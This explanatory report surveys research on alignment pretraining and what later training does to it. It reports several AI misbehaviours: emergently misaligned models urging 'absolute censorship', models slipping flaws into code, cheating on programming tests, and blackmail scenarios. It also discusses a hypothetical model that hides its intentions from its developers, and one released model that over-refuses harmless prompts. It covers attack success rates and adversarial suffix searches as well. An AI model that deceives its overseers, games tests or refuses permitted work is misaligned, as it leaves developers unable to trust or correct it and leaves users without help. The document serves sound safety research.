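Training a model on a narrow set of harmful examples can make it misaligned in unrelated areas, an effect known as emergent misalignment. Tice and colleagues fine-tuned all four of their main models on three sets of bad advice, about medicine, money and extreme sports. Every model became broadly misaligned, and none of the four kinds of training text protected consistently better than the others. One might expect alignment documents to protect a model from this effect if they gave it deep-seated values.

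This was also true of the model with aligned documents. After fine-tuning on risky financial advice, it recommended "absolute censorship" when asked what it would do as ruler of the world. The documents had changed the model's default behaviour without making that behaviour hard to undo. They may have taught the model what a good AI assistant does while leaving it just as able to play other characters, which the harmful examples then brought out. This explanation is an inference, since the team did not look inside the models.

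### Whether the method could backfire

Some people worry that alignment documents could do harm in more capable models, which might recognize the documents as artificial because nothing else in the training text refers to the events they describe. Language models are good at inferring who wrote a text and why, and there is some evidence that they give less weight to sources that look unreliable.

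A capable model might then conclude that its makers had invented many stories to influence its behaviour. If it saw itself as a character like the hero of *The Matrix*, who rebels after discovering that those in power have built a false world around him, it might distrust its developers and hide its intentions from them. Documents that made a small model safer could therefore make a more perceptive one more dangerous. Proponents of this argument prefer open methods, such as giving the model written principles that make no false claims about the world.

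Defenders of alignment documents doubt several of these steps. A model has no settled identity during pretraining, and to resent the documents it would need either to understand its situation at that stage or to recall them in detail much later. By then it would have trained on many other kinds of synthetic text, so it is unclear why it would single out the stories about good AI behaviour. Ordinary post-training also changes a model on purpose, and a model that starts with poor values might resent that more than one that starts with good values. Developers could also remove the deception by saying in the training text that the documents are synthetic and what they are for.

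The evidence on whether models discount such documents is mixed. In one fine-tuning study, models took up a document's claims about as well when its source was labelled unreliable. But beliefs that contradicted basic knowledge of the world remained fragile, and the models represented them differently from real knowledge. The study used around 20 million tokens, far fewer than the billions used in alignment pretraining.

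No experiment has produced a model that turned against its developers because it understood why alignment documents were in its training data, and the people who raise this possibility call it speculative. The models in these experiments had at most 6.9 billion parameters and were probably too weak to test it. If the argument is right, it limits what small models can show about large ones for a reason unrelated to capacity, because the harm would begin only once a model understood the documents' purpose.

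## Whether a value is stored as many facts or as one pattern

If a model has to learn a value as thousands of separate judgements, each with its own threshold, a small model should drop most of them. If the judgements follow from one pattern, the model can learn it from every document, and the pattern may take up very little of its capacity. The model that Tice and colleagues trained also improved on the held-out scenarios, so it must have learned at least part of the material as a pattern.

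### How much of the text a model could keep

A rough calculation suggests that the model can't have kept the documents word for word. If we assume that each of the 5 billion tokens carries 2 to 3 bits that a model could not predict from its general knowledge of English, the documents contain 10 to 15 billion such bits. A model with 6.9 billion parameters can store about 14 billion bits at the 2 bits per parameter measured for facts, or about 25 billion at the 3.6 bits that Morris and colleagues measured. Storing the documents would therefore take between 40 per cent of the model's capacity and slightly more than all of it.

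The web text is 100 times as large and also takes up capacity. If capacity were split in proportion to the amount of text, the documents would get 140 to 250 million bits. For documents of 1,000 tokens, that is roughly 30 to 50 bits each, or the content of 10 to 25 tokens.

A model that can't store its examples one by one can still lower its loss by learning what they have in common. Morris and colleagues observed this shift. They first trained models on sequences of 64 tokens, each token picked at random from a vocabulary of 2,048, so the models had no pattern to generalize from. Each token carries 11 bits, so each sequence holds 704. Models stored small datasets completely, but with larger ones the amount stored levelled off at about 3.6 bits per parameter. A model with 6.9 million parameters stopped at about 25 million bits, or about 36,000 sequences.

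The researchers then switched to passages of web text. As they enlarged the dataset, the amount a model memorized rose until the model was full, and then fell. The loss on unseen text rose as the dataset approached the model's capacity and fell quickly once the dataset exceeded it. One theory is that a full model has to share information between passages to save space, and that the shared information also helps it predict new text.

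Morris and colleagues also gave each model the first 32 tokens of a passage and checked whether it reproduced the rest exactly. Models trained on very small datasets completed every passage. Models trained on the largest datasets still completed some, but they did about as well on passages they had not been trained on, so they were predicting those endings rather than recalling them.

At the same assumed 2 to 3 bits per token, the web text in the experiment by Tice and colleagues held 40 to 110 times as much information as their model could store. The model therefore probably kept only what the alignment documents had in common. This is an inference, because Morris and colleagues studied ordinary web passages, not a small set of documents with its own theme.

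### Small models can find a rule sooner

Limited capacity might even help a model learn a rule instead of a list of answers. Song and Ye (2026) studied this in *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* using division in modular arithmetic, where numbers wrap around at a prime such as 113. They trained small models on half of all possible problems and tested them on the other half.

Some models learned the rule straight away even though they had more than enough capacity to store all the answers. Song and Ye attribute this to speed. For each model size, they measured how many passes through the data it took to solve the unseen problems, and how many it took to memorize the same amount of information when the answers were random. Smaller models learned the rule faster than they could memorize. Larger models did both faster, but memorization sped up more. Above a certain size, models grokked the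 rule only after memorizing the answers.

The time needed to memorize depended mainly on *f*, the fraction of the model's capacity that the random answers would fill:

passes needed to memorize ≈ 12 × e^(11.1*f*).

Answers that fill a tenth of the capacity take about 37 passes, while answers that fill half take about 3,100. Song and Ye suggest that examples sharing the same parameters may repeatedly disturb one another, which is similar to the interference Huang and colleagues describe.

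Very small models learned neither the answers nor the rule. For several primes, the smallest models that succeeded had only slightly fewer parameters than they would have needed to store the answers, so learning the rule did not greatly reduce the capacity a model needed.

These models also trained only on division. In Huang and colleagues' pretraining runs, the examples were mixed with ordinary text, and the small models did worse than the large ones on the rarest tasks. A small model may learn a rule rather than a list when it trains on a single subject, but still lose the rule when the training data includes other material. Values are also less exact than division, so a sample of cases supports a general principle less clearly.

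The experiment also shows how uncertain the storage estimate is. Song and Ye used a method similar to the one that had given 3.6 bits per parameter, but measured only about 0.8 in their models. At that rate, the alignment documents would not fit in a 6.9-billion-parameter model.

### Why exceptions may need memorizing

Some material has no pattern that a model could learn instead of memorizing individual examples. In *Does Learning Require Memorization?*, Feldman (2019) argues on theoretical grounds that a program may have to memorize rare examples to do well on new ones. He considers programs that sort examples into classes, such as photographs into kinds of animal. The class of birds contains many subgroups, including different species photographed close up, in foliage or against the sky. A few subgroups are common and many are rare. A program often can't classify members of a subgroup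 reliably until it has seen at least one.

Suppose a subgroup appears exactly once in the training data. It may be so rare that the program will hardly ever meet it again, and then remembering the example is useless. It may also turn up fairly regularly, in which case the one example helps with all the later ones. The program can't tell which from a single example, so the only way to avoid missing the useful cases is to memorize the useless ones as well. Each such example that it gets wrong adds at least this much to its expected error rate:

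τ = E[α²(1 − α)^(*n*−1)] / E[α(1 − α)^(*n*−1)].

Here *n* is the number of training examples, α is the frequency of a subgroup, and E is the average over the possible frequencies. The formula gives the average frequency of a subgroup that has appeared exactly once.

Feldman works through a case with 50,000 subgroups and 50,000 training examples. The subgroups' frequencies follow Zipf's law, so the second most common subgroup is half as common as the first, the third is a third as common, and so on. About 17 per cent of the training examples are the only example from their subgroup. If a program doesn't fit these examples, its error rate rises by about 7 percentage points, when the best possible rate is about 15 per cent.

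Feldman uses "memorization" somewhat differently from Morris and colleagues. For him, a model has memorized an example if it gets the example right after training on it and would probably have got it wrong without that training. What it memorizes can still help with other examples from the same subgroup. *Memorizing Long-tail Data Can Help Generalization Through Composition* (2025) suggests that a model can also combine rare things it has memorized to handle new cases.

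*An Empirical Study of Memorization in NLP* (2022) was the first to test Feldman's theory on language tasks. The survey *Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail* (2025) cites studies of both images and language as support for the theory, but notes that it is unclear how well the theoretical settings represent more typical datasets. The theory is about classification, so applying it to a model's behavior is an inference.

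Arbitrary rules and exceptions are the parts of a value system most like Feldman's rare subgroups. The charter that Baines and colleagues invented for AI clerks contains an example. When several crews qualify for a trading run, it goes to the crew with the fewest runs that year. Ties go to the crew that has waited longest, then to the one with the most recorded deferrals that quarter, and finally to the one with the lowest registry rank. Someone who knew only that the charter is loosely egalitarian might guess the first two steps, but not that deferrals count before registry rank. A model that hasn't stored that rule can get the cases that depend on it right only by luck.

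Developers' principles differ in how much of this material they contain. Windows on Theory's *Thoughts on Claude's Constitution* (2026), by a member of OpenAI's alignment team, describes OpenAI's Model Spec as a collection of principles and rules, each with a specific authority. Anthropic's constitution is closer to a description of Claude's character. If Feldman's argument carries over, a small model should learn a description of a character more easily than a long list of rules and their order of priority.

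### Choosing a character the model already knows

A model might need very little extra capacity to store a general disposition that it has already learned from ordinary text. Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) argue in *The Persona Selection Model* that a model learns to simulate many characters because predicting a text often means predicting the people in it. They treat each training example as evidence about what sort of character would respond that way. Minder and colleagues built on this idea.

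On this view, training a model to slip security flaws into code makes it more likely to adopt a malicious character, so it also behaves badly in situations unrelated to code. If the user in the training examples asks for insecure code, the same answers no longer suggest malice, and the model doesn't become broadly misaligned. The theory also explains why outdated bird names led the model to adopt a 19th-century persona in Clarke and colleagues' experiments.

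A model needs only about 20 bits of information to select one familiar character from a million equally likely ones. Storing the characters takes far more, but pretraining favours storing them anyway because they help predict web text. Alignment documents might therefore change behaviour mainly by making good characters more likely when the text is about an AI.

Some of the evidence comes from models' internal activity. Marks and colleagues cite work on GPT-4o that found a pattern of activity that strongly influences emergent misalignment. The same pattern was active when the model processed quotations from morally questionable characters in pretraining documents. Other researchers found a direction in models' activity that corresponds to being an assistant and was already present before post-training.

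Fine-tuning experiments suggest that a model's disposition can be changed by training very few numbers. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) cites studies that produced broad misalignment in models of different families and sizes, even when training could change a model only through a single rank-1 adapter. Such an adapter leaves the original parameters unchanged and adds a correction, built from two lists of numbers, to one table of them. For a table with 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, training adjusts 8,192 numbers instead of nearly 17 million.

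Researchers still disagree about why such narrow training has broad effects. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) found the effect more brittle than earlier work implied. A few good examples seemed to realign misaligned models almost immediately, but this was largely because the good and bad examples differed in length. When the lengths matched, the models could become misaligned and recover repeatedly.

Selection can't supply a character that is missing from the training data. Marks and colleagues point out that few stories feature an AI that is comfortable with being switched off, can coordinate with many copies of itself or doesn't mind lacking a lasting memory. They recommend describing such characters explicitly in pretraining data. Alignment documents have to teach these traits as something new, so a model probably needs more examples and more capacity to learn them than to learn ordinary kindness.

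A small model may also represent fewer characters, or represent them less accurately. Marks and colleagues compare some of the strange mistakes AI assistants make to those of an author who lacks the skill to write a character better. A small model might likewise adopt an honest character but portray it badly, and a behavioural test could not distinguish this from having learned nothing. Marks and colleagues list the effect of model size among the questions they want studied.

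### When a description becomes behaviour

Training a model on descriptions of a character can be enough to change what the model does. In one experiment that Marks and colleagues cite, a model was trained on many paraphrases of the statement that an AI assistant called Pangolin responds in German. When told to respond as Pangolin, the model answered in German, although it had seen no examples of Pangolin doing so. But the experiment tested only one simple trait, repeated many times, and the model already knew German.

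Descriptions that rely on the word "not" are less dependable. Baines and colleagues cite *Negation Neglect* (Mayne and colleagues, 2026) as evidence that models can learn implanted knowledge imperfectly when the documents contain negations. Many principles for AI are prohibitions, and many exceptions are cases where a rule does not apply. If a model retains the topic of such a sentence but loses the negation, a document about an AI that does not deceive its users could strengthen its association between AI and deception. This is an inference, but it is a reason to describe what the AI does rather than what it avoids.

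Worked examples also help. Baines and colleagues trained a 12-billion-parameter model on documents about their charter, then fine-tuned it on cases where the charter and the cheapest choice agreed. When the two conflicted, the model followed the charter 65 per cent of the time, compared with 37 per cent when the documents described the charter without worked examples, and 22 per cent for a model that had not seen the documents. If the model had grasped the general principle, removing the examples should have mattered less.

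### What happens when the model's size changes

Together, these arguments imply that a small model will keep the general disposition in alignment documents and lose the arbitrary rules and exceptions. Some results fit this prediction, but others are evidence against it.

Baines and colleagues midtrained models of different sizes on the same charter documents, mixed in equal parts with ordinary text. All the models then trained on the same cases in which the charter and the cheapest choice agreed. The table shows how often two of the models followed the charter when it conflicted with the cheapest choice. The comparison models had trained on ordinary text only.

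| Midtraining tokens | 4 billion parameters, charter documents | 4 billion, ordinary text | 12 billion parameters, charter documents | 12 billion, ordinary text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 11% | 12% | 18% | 21% |
| 5 million | 11% | 10% | 39% | 29% |
| 19 million | – | – | 49% | 18% |
| 50 million | 12% | 9% | 65% | 22% |

The documents made almost no difference to the smaller model, which had not learned even a general preference for the charter over profit. It seems to have had trouble turning a description into behaviour. After fine-tuning on examples that chose the charter over profit, it chose correctly about 95 per cent of the time, so the rules were not too complicated for it. Rarity can't explain the failure either, because the documents made up half of the midtraining text. Lack of capacity is an unlikely explanation, since at 2 to 3 bits per token even 50 million tokens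 would fill less than 2 per cent of the model's capacity, although pretraining had presumably used much of that capacity already.

The documents may still have had some effect. When 2 per cent of the fine-tuning examples favoured the charter over profit, the 4-billion-parameter model with the most charter training followed the charter in 26 per cent of conflicts, compared with 11 per cent for the model trained without the documents. Each figure comes from a single training run, so the difference might be due to chance. If it is real, the smaller model had kept something from the documents that it could use only after seeing clear examples.

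The results for individual rules fit the prediction better. In another experiment, the documents covered all seven clauses of the charter, but the fine-tuning examples demonstrated only five. All the models learned those five. On the other two, the documents raised the share of correct choices from 26 to 37 per cent in a model with 27 billion parameters and from 19 to 53 per cent in one with 110 billion. The two models came from different families, so size may not be the only reason the larger one gained more.

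Models sometimes remembered a rule but didn't follow it. One model with 26 billion parameters sometimes quoted the charter word for word in its reasoning and chose the cheaper crew anyway. The researchers could not tell whether it had forgotten some of the rules or was ignoring them.

Baines and colleagues also invented a programming language, Python 4, with arbitrary rules. For example, every line ends with two semicolons, and there is a third truth value called "Perhaps" besides true and false. They gave larger models proportionally more documents, up to 200 million tokens for the one with 110 billion parameters. They then fine-tuned the models on examples that demonstrated four of the rules and left out four others. At every size, the models followed the omitted rules less often as fine-tuning went on, so extra capacity and documents did not prevent the decline.

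Minder and colleagues found almost the opposite of the prediction that a general disposition would be the easier part to store. Their two models gained about equally on questions about the constitution, but only the larger one, which had also trained on more text, changed its general priorities. In moral dilemmas it ranked truthfulness and justice highest, while the smaller model and models without early reflections favoured learning and creativity.

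A possible explanation is that "disposition" covers two abilities. A model can learn to recognise the kind of answer a constitution favours without learning to apply the same values to unfamiliar dilemmas. Recognising the answer may take little capacity, while applying the values may require understanding a dilemma well enough to see which values are at stake. The four-billion-parameter model's failure with the charter would also fit this explanation, but neither experiment tested it.

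Minder and colleagues also found signs that a model stores different parts of its good behaviour separately. Other researchers had shown that a single direction in a model's internal activity controls refusals. When the team removed this direction, its 3-billion-parameter models lost most of their resistance to harmful requests. The models with early reflections still did better than the others on the constitution and in the dilemmas, so those values did not depend on the refusal direction alone.

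Individual articles of the constitution, by contrast, behaved somewhat like separate facts. In the test where post-training left out all mention of an article, the model with early reflections still cited four of the five articles tested. The reflections had very rarely cited the fifth in pretraining. This result would fit a threshold for each article, where the model retains an article only if it is cited often enough in pretraining, but one article is little evidence.

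No experiment has measured how model size affects how well models learn general values and arbitrary exceptions in pretraining. The pretraining studies either used one model size or varied the amount of text along with model size, and Baines and colleagues started from models that had already finished pretraining. A suitable experiment would train models of several sizes from scratch on the same mixture, including documents that teach one broad principle and a set of arbitrary exceptions, each at a known frequency. Researchers would then test the principle in unfamiliar situations and each exception separately. They would also need to ask the models to state the rules, because a model that has forgotten an exception needs different training from one that remembers it but doesn't apply it.

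## How much safety material to mix in, and when

Several experiments suggest that removing too much harmful text from pretraining data, though meant to make a model safer, makes the model harder to correct later. This may be because it never learns clearly what it should avoid.

### Adding toxic text on purpose

Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, began with a toy model that had to represent 12 patterns in a space of only four dimensions. It couldn't give each pattern a separate direction, so the patterns had to overlap. The researchers defined a pattern's entanglement as its largest overlap with any other pattern, from 0 for directions at right angles to 1 for directions along the same line. With *N* patterns in *M* dimensions, the highest entanglement can't fall below

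√((*N* − *M*) / ((*N* − 1) × *M*)),

which is 0.43 for the toy model. In practice, common patterns had an entanglement of about 0.8. A pattern with few training examples was more entangled than the others, and the difference shrank as the researchers added examples.

Entanglement makes a model harder to correct. If toxicity shares a direction with something useful, suppressing one also damages the other.

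To test this on language models, Li and colleagues trained models with 1 billion parameters on about 20 billion tokens of clean web text. They added posts from 4chan, an anonymous forum with a lot of abuse, at shares of 0 to 25 per cent in steps of five percentage points. Every model saw the same amount of clean text, and they trained each version twice with different random seeds.

The models became steadily better at recognising toxic text as the share of 4chan rose. The team also compared the two models at the extremes, with no 4chan and with 25 per cent, by training a linear probe on every attention head to judge whether a passage was toxic. A linear probe is a simple classifier that reads part of a model's internal activity, and an attention head is a component that carries information between positions in the text. Average accuracy was only about 1 percentage point higher in the 25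 per cent model, but more of its heads distinguished toxic text very well.

Those heads matter for steering, which corrects a model by shifting its internal activity as it generates text. The team shifted 30 heads away from toxicity at three strengths, and an automatic scorer rated the toxicity of the output from 0 to 100. The table also gives the loss on ordinary text, which rises when steering damages the model.

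| Steering | Toxicity, clean text only | Toxicity, 10% 4chan | Loss, clean text only | Loss, 10% 4chan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 41.4 | 49.5 | 2.60 | 2.62 |
| Weak | 36.3 | 16.3 | 2.63 | 2.65 |
| Medium | 28.3 | 8.2 | 2.72 | 2.85 |
| Strong | 19.8 | 2.6 | 2.88 | 3.23 |

Before steering, the model trained on 4chan data was more toxic than the clean model. Weak steering made it less toxic than strong steering made the clean model, and did much less damage. Strong steering harmed the 4chan model more than the clean one, so the 4chan model's advantage is clearest when steering is weak.

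Steering worked best when 4chan made up about 10 per cent of the training data. With more 4chan, toxicity after steering rose again, but stayed below that of the model trained only on clean text. Toxicity after preference training followed a similar curve, from 38.9 with no 4chan to 27.5 at 10 per cent, 26.9 at 15 and 29.3 at 20. Adding 4chan made very little difference to fine-tuning on examples, after which toxicity was between 37 and 40 at every share.

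The best share might differ with model size. A larger model has more dimensions, so it may need fewer examples to separate a rare concept from others. This is an inference from the toy experiment, because Li and colleagues tested only one size of language model. They advise developers to find the right share by experiment.

### Rewritten text, refusals, moral education and tags

Maini and colleagues also found that training only on harmless text made a model less safe. They scored web pages from 0 (harmless) to 5 (very harmful) and trained 1.7-billion-parameter models on different selections of those pages. Their main measure was the attack success rate, the share of harmful requests that a model complies with. They measured it after fine-tuning the models on school mathematics problems, because even harmless fine-tuning can weaken safety training.

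| Pretraining text | Attack success rate after harmless fine-tuning |
|---|---|
| Unfiltered web text | 38.8% |
| Only pages scored 0 | 43.8% |
| Rewritten versions of pages scored 1 to 3 added | 33.6% |
| Refusals based on pages scored 4 and 5 added | 25.1% |
| Moral education added | 20.0% |
| Warning tags added | about 8% |

By these figures, moral education lowered the rate by about 5 points, less than refusals (8.5 points) or tags (about 12), although the team says moral education brought the largest gain. The contributions are hard to separate because each version kept everything from the one before. Moral education might have lowered the rate more if the team had added it first. Each new kind of text also increased the total amount of safety material, which could account for part of the improvement.

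The team inserted the tag at random positions in each unsafe passage, with the number of tags equal to 5 per cent of the passage's length. Rates of 3 and 10 per cent worked less well. A model trained this way learns to predict the tag in harmful text, and a method called SafeBeam uses those predictions to steer what the model writes. SafeBeam keeps several possible continuations at each step, discards the half most likely to lead to the tag, and chooses the most probable of the rest. When the team introduced the tags only in fine-tuning, the attack success rate was about 30 per cent, almost four times as high as when the model learned them in pretraining.

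A developer who tested these models only after post-training would have missed most of the difference. Right after pretraining, the attack success rate was 44 per cent for the standard model and 11 per cent for the model trained on the full set of safety material. Post-training, which included safety examples for both, made them look about equally safe. The difference returned when the team fine-tuned both models on mathematics.

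The attack success rate may be low partly because the model is reluctant to answer requests in general. Maini and colleagues found no increase in refusals of harmless requests on their own test. But when Minder and colleagues tested the released model, it refused 33 per cent of harmless prompts, compared with 14 to 17 per cent for models they had trained with reflections. When they post-trained it on their own conversations instead, it refused 17 per cent of harmless prompts but complied with more harmful requests.

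### Removing a subject from the training text

Removing text can work well when the aim is to keep a model from learning specialist knowledge. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tried to produce models that knew little about biology relevant to weapons. They listed 6,178 technical terms and removed every document that contained at least two of them, which came to 8.4 per cent of the pretraining documents. They trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on 550 billion tokens, with and without the filter, and repeated some of the filtered data so that the totals matched.

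On multiple-choice questions about the subject, the filter lowered accuracy from 43 to 35 per cent. In a harder version, where the model rated each answer without access to the others, accuracy fell from 36 per cent to 24 per cent, which is about the same as guessing. Average scores on general tests hardly changed. Teaching the filtered models the missing material was also difficult with about 300 million tokens of fine-tuning.

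The relevant text probably made up much less than 8.4 per cent of the data, because a list of terms also catches harmless biology. When the team ran a trained classifier with a strict cut-off on the flagged documents, it removed only 0.94 per cent of all pretraining documents. If that is closer to the true share, the unfiltered model had learned specialist facts from about 1 per cent of its documents. This is an inference, since the team reports no test scores for the model trained with the strict cut-off.

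O'Brien and colleagues suggest that removal worked for biology because precise knowledge comes from a small number of documents, and a model that never sees them can't work it out from the rest. They suggest it didn't work for toxicity because a tendency such as writing insults or going along with harmful requests needs no precise knowledge, so a model can pick it up from many kinds of text or from a few examples in a prompt. They also count following a set of principles as a tendency.

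To check this idea, they tested two of the models that Maini and colleagues released. The model trained on filtered text was only slightly harder to corrupt by fine-tuning than the one trained on unfiltered text, but it was much easier to mislead with a prompt containing examples of harmful answers. The result supports the distinction, although both models were small. It also fits Tice and colleagues' finding that adding aligned documents lowered the misalignment rate far more than removing text about AI did.

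O'Brien and colleagues also tried to make their filtered model know even less about biology. In the last part of training, they added biology papers that another language model had rewritten with incorrect details. The papers gave no clear benefit and often raised the filtered model's test scores. The researchers suspect that the text made the model familiar enough with biology to guess answers. The other model also rewrote each paper separately, so the false details weren't consistent from one paper to the next. Alignment documents could fail in the same way if they mention the right subjects but contradict one another about how an AI should behave.

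*Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) describes removing individual tokens instead of whole documents, and reports that this filtering became more effective as models grew. One possible reason is that a larger model would have learned more from the removed text, so removing it makes a bigger difference. This would fit the evidence that larger models learn rarer material, but the effect of removing text doesn't show how much a small model would gain from adding some.

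### Starting early or late

Developers also have to decide when to introduce safety material. Sam, Goyal and colleagues (2026) tested this in *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?*, using the rewritten text, refusals and tags that Maini and colleagues had developed. They trained models with 1.7 billion parameters on 600 billion tokens. One model received safety material from the start. Two others trained only on harmless text for the first 20 or 60 per cent of the run, and a fourth did so throughout.

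The best time to start adding safety material depended on how the model produced its answers. With ordinary sampling, the models that started 20 or 60 per cent of the way through pretraining were the safest straight after pretraining, and the model trained only on harmless text was the least safe. The later starts also did best after post-training. After further fine-tuning on mathematics, starting at 20 per cent worked best.

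With SafeBeam, starting from the beginning worked best at all three stages. SafeBeam needs a model that can predict the warning tag accurately, and the model that started from the beginning had the most training at this. The researchers also trained probes to distinguish harmful from harmless web pages using the model's internal activity. The probes worked best on the model trained on tagged text from the beginning. Without tags, starting early only slightly improved the separation between harmful and harmless pages.

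A model that clearly separated harmful from harmless text internally therefore didn't necessarily give the safest ordinary answers. A model can represent this difference without using it to decide what to write, and SafeBeam may be valuable because it uses the difference to guide what the model writes.

An early start wasn't best against every attack, even with SafeBeam. One attack used an automated search to find strings of characters that make a model comply when added to a harmful request. With SafeBeam, the models that started at 20 or 60 per cent resisted these strings much better than the other two. With ordinary sampling, the starting point made no noticeable difference.

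Sam and colleagues suggest that safety material introduced too early may interfere with learning basic language, leaving the model with shallow rules about what to avoid. A model that already understands language might connect the same material to more of what it knows. They did not test this explanation, and the general ability scores give it little support. The model given safety material from the start averaged 37.2 per cent over seven tests, while the others averaged between 35.6 and 36.7.

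The early start also helped with factual knowledge. On trivia questions, the models scored 12.7, 10.0, 5.8 and 6.0 per cent, in order from the earliest start to none. If safety material had crowded facts out of a small model, earlier starts should have lowered the scores. But the rewritten pages contained facts that the model trained only on harmless text may never have seen, so the comparison doesn't isolate competition for capacity.

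### Timing and amount change together

A model that starts earlier also sees more safety material. If the mixture stayed the same once the material appeared, the four models trained on that mixture for 600, 480, 240 and 0 billion tokens. Differences between them could come from when the material was introduced, how much of it they saw, or both.

Sam and colleagues acknowledge this problem. They reply that more safety material didn't consistently produce a safer model, so timing must matter beyond the total quantity. Their results rule out the simplest explanation, that more is always better, but an intermediate amount could still be best. Li and colleagues found such a peak when they varied only the amount of toxic text. A similar peak here would make the models with intermediate amounts the safest, regardless of when the material appeared. The SafeBeam results are even harder to interpret,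 because the model that usually did best had both the earliest start and the most material.

In the tagged versions, an earlier start also exposes the model to more harmful text, because the tags sit in harmful web pages.

Minder and colleagues avoided most of these problems by training their early-reflection and late-reflection models on exactly the same reflections. The early model's advantage in the dilemmas was 19 percentage points in the larger run but only about 4 in the smaller one. Timing therefore appears to matter for values even when the amount is fixed, and it may matter more in larger runs.

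Another model was trained on every reflection twice, once during pretraining and once at the end. Like the model with early reflections only, it did well on the constitution and in the dilemmas. Both this model and the one with late reflections only resisted harmful requests better than the model with early reflections only. Recent exposure seems to matter more than early exposure for refusing harmful requests.

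Even with the total matched, the late model received its reflections much closer together than the early model did, because they all came in a short final stage. Huang and colleagues found that bunching the same examples together can change how well a model learns them. A fully controlled test would need to vary the starting point and the spacing separately.

The training stage can also matter when the material is the same. In *Safety Mid-Training*, Zhao, Jiang and colleagues (2026) had a model with 4 billion parameters reason through harmful and harmless requests, then used that reasoning for either midtraining or fine-tuning. The attack success rate fell to 7.5 per cent with midtraining but stayed at 22.8 per cent with fine-tuning, the same as with standard fine-tuning on other examples. Both stages came after pretraining, so the difference may lie in the training method more than the timing.

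### Share, amount and model size

Zhao and colleagues also varied the share of harmful requests in the midtraining data while keeping the total amount of data fixed. The attack success rate stayed high when the data had no harmful requests. It fell to zero when the data had only harmful requests, but the model then refused many harmless requests and did worse on general tests. A share of one quarter gave the best balance between safety and usefulness.

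That quarter can't be compared directly with the 10 per cent that worked best for Li and colleagues, because the quarter is a share of a midtraining stage of about 200 million tokens, while the 10 per cent is a share of all the text the model was trained on. Neither experiment shows whether a model responds to the share of examples or their number, because the two rose together in both.

The number of tokens is also a poor guide to how much safety a dataset adds. Zhao and colleagues compared their dataset of 200 million tokens with one of 2.7 billion from Maini and colleagues and one of 1.3 billion from Tice and colleagues. After fine-tuning on equal numbers of safety and general examples, the smallest dataset gave the lowest attack success rate at each of three model sizes. At 1.7 billion parameters, the rate was 8.9 per cent with Zhao's dataset, 12.4 per cent with Maini's and 12.3 per cent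 with Tice's. The test used harmful requests, which Zhao's dataset addressed directly, while Tice's documents mostly concern an AI's own conduct.

This work also covers the widest range of model sizes among these experiments. The table shows attack success rates before and after midtraining on data written by either the model itself or Claude Sonnet 4.6.

| Model | Before midtraining | After, own data | After, data from Claude |
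|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2, 1 billion parameters | 31.3% | 10.1% | 14.4% |
| Llama 3.2, 3 billion | 41.4% | 5.9% | 8.4% |
| Qwen3, 1.7 billion | 30.4% | 8.4% | 11.9% |
| Qwen3, 4 billion | 34.1% | 6.6% | 7.6% |
| Qwen3, 8 billion | 25.4% | 4.9% | 4.0% |

Even the smallest model learned a great deal, and its vulnerability to attack fell by about two thirds when it trained on data it had written itself. Within each family, the smaller models were still easier to attack. Small models' poorer writing can't fully explain this, because the pattern also appears when they train on data from Claude. Small models may have less capacity to retain what they are taught, or they may be worse at recognising disguised harmful requests.

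These results are weak evidence about rare material. The models had already finished pretraining, and safety examples made up a large part of the short stage that followed. Safety text was probably common in the experiments on 1.7-billion-parameter models too, since the rewritten web pages alone contained 100 billion tokens. Only the reflections clearly made up less than one per cent of the training text, but Minder and colleagues changed the model's size and the amount of text together, so the two effects can't be separated.

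No pretraining study has varied the share of alignment data and model size independently. One could train models with 100 million, 1 billion and 7 billion parameters on the same web text, with alignment data at 0.1, 1 and 10 per cent. If the small models needed a larger share than the large ones to change their behaviour, that would support the capacity view. A second set of runs could keep the number of alignment documents fixed while adding more web text, to test whether that number still changes behaviour as the share falls. Cost is one obstacle, since O'Brien and colleagues paid for their pretraining runs, all at a single model size, under a computing contract worth $476,000.

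## Whether later training erases what pretraining taught

On the fourth view, the large amount of training that follows the alignment data decides how a model behaves. Tice and colleagues found that most of the benefit of their documents survived post-training. However, their post-training did not include the reinforcement learning on reasoning tasks that leading models now go through.

### Adding reasoning training

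OpenAI ran a similar test that included reasoning training, using three copies of a model about the size of o4-mini that had finished ordinary pretraining. The first copy trained only on 230,000 of Tice and colleagues' documents about well-behaved AI systems, or about 340 million tokens. The second trained on the same number of documents about AI systems that misbehave, and the third skipped this stage. All three were then trained to reason, first on examples and then through reinforcement learning on mathematics, coding and similar questions. The team left out safety training, which could have hidden or strengthened the effect of the documents.

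Of the three models, the one trained on aligned documents did best on the two-choice questions published with the documents, and the one trained on misaligned documents did worst, as expected. The gaps were smaller than in the original experiment, and smaller still on the textbook questions, which are less like the documents.

The order did not hold in tests that were less like the documents. In five of seven chat tests, the models trained on aligned and misaligned documents scored similarly. One of the seven used real ChatGPT conversations chosen because they tend to draw deceptive replies. The model trained on aligned documents did better in a blackmail scenario, but the one trained on misaligned documents did better in a test of concern for people's long-term wellbeing. When the three models were tested as agents, for example on programming tasks they could pass only by cheating, their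 average scores did not differ significantly.

This pattern is a failure of generalization. The model still answered similar questions differently after reasoning training, so it had learned something from the documents and kept it, but what it learned didn't carry over to realistic conversations and tasks. Lack of capacity can't explain this, because the documents were the only text in their stage of training, so no common material competed with them there.

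Models trained on either set of documents behaved at least as well on every chat test as the model that saw neither. OpenAI suggests that training on documents about AI conduct, of either kind, may have made the subject more prominent to the model. Scores on all the chat tests except blackmail also improved during reinforcement learning, although that training did not target good conduct. OpenAI calls the results preliminary and says that 340 million tokens may have been too few, or that adding the documents earlier might have a more lasting effect.

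### What fine-tuning does to Gemini

Google DeepMind's 2026 post *SFT Drives Gemini's Safety Properties* (SFT is supervised fine-tuning) also suggests that later training matters, but fine-tuning more than reinforcement learning. Researchers used Google's usual examples to fine-tune versions of Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash that had only been pretrained, then compared them with the released models, which had also gone through the remaining stages of training. The fine-tuned and released versions scored much the same on ethical dilemmas, harmful requests, cheating at programming and a sample of 50,000 user prompts.

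The researchers credit the combination of pretraining and fine-tuning, and they warn that the same may not be true of other models. This comparison can't show how much each contributed.

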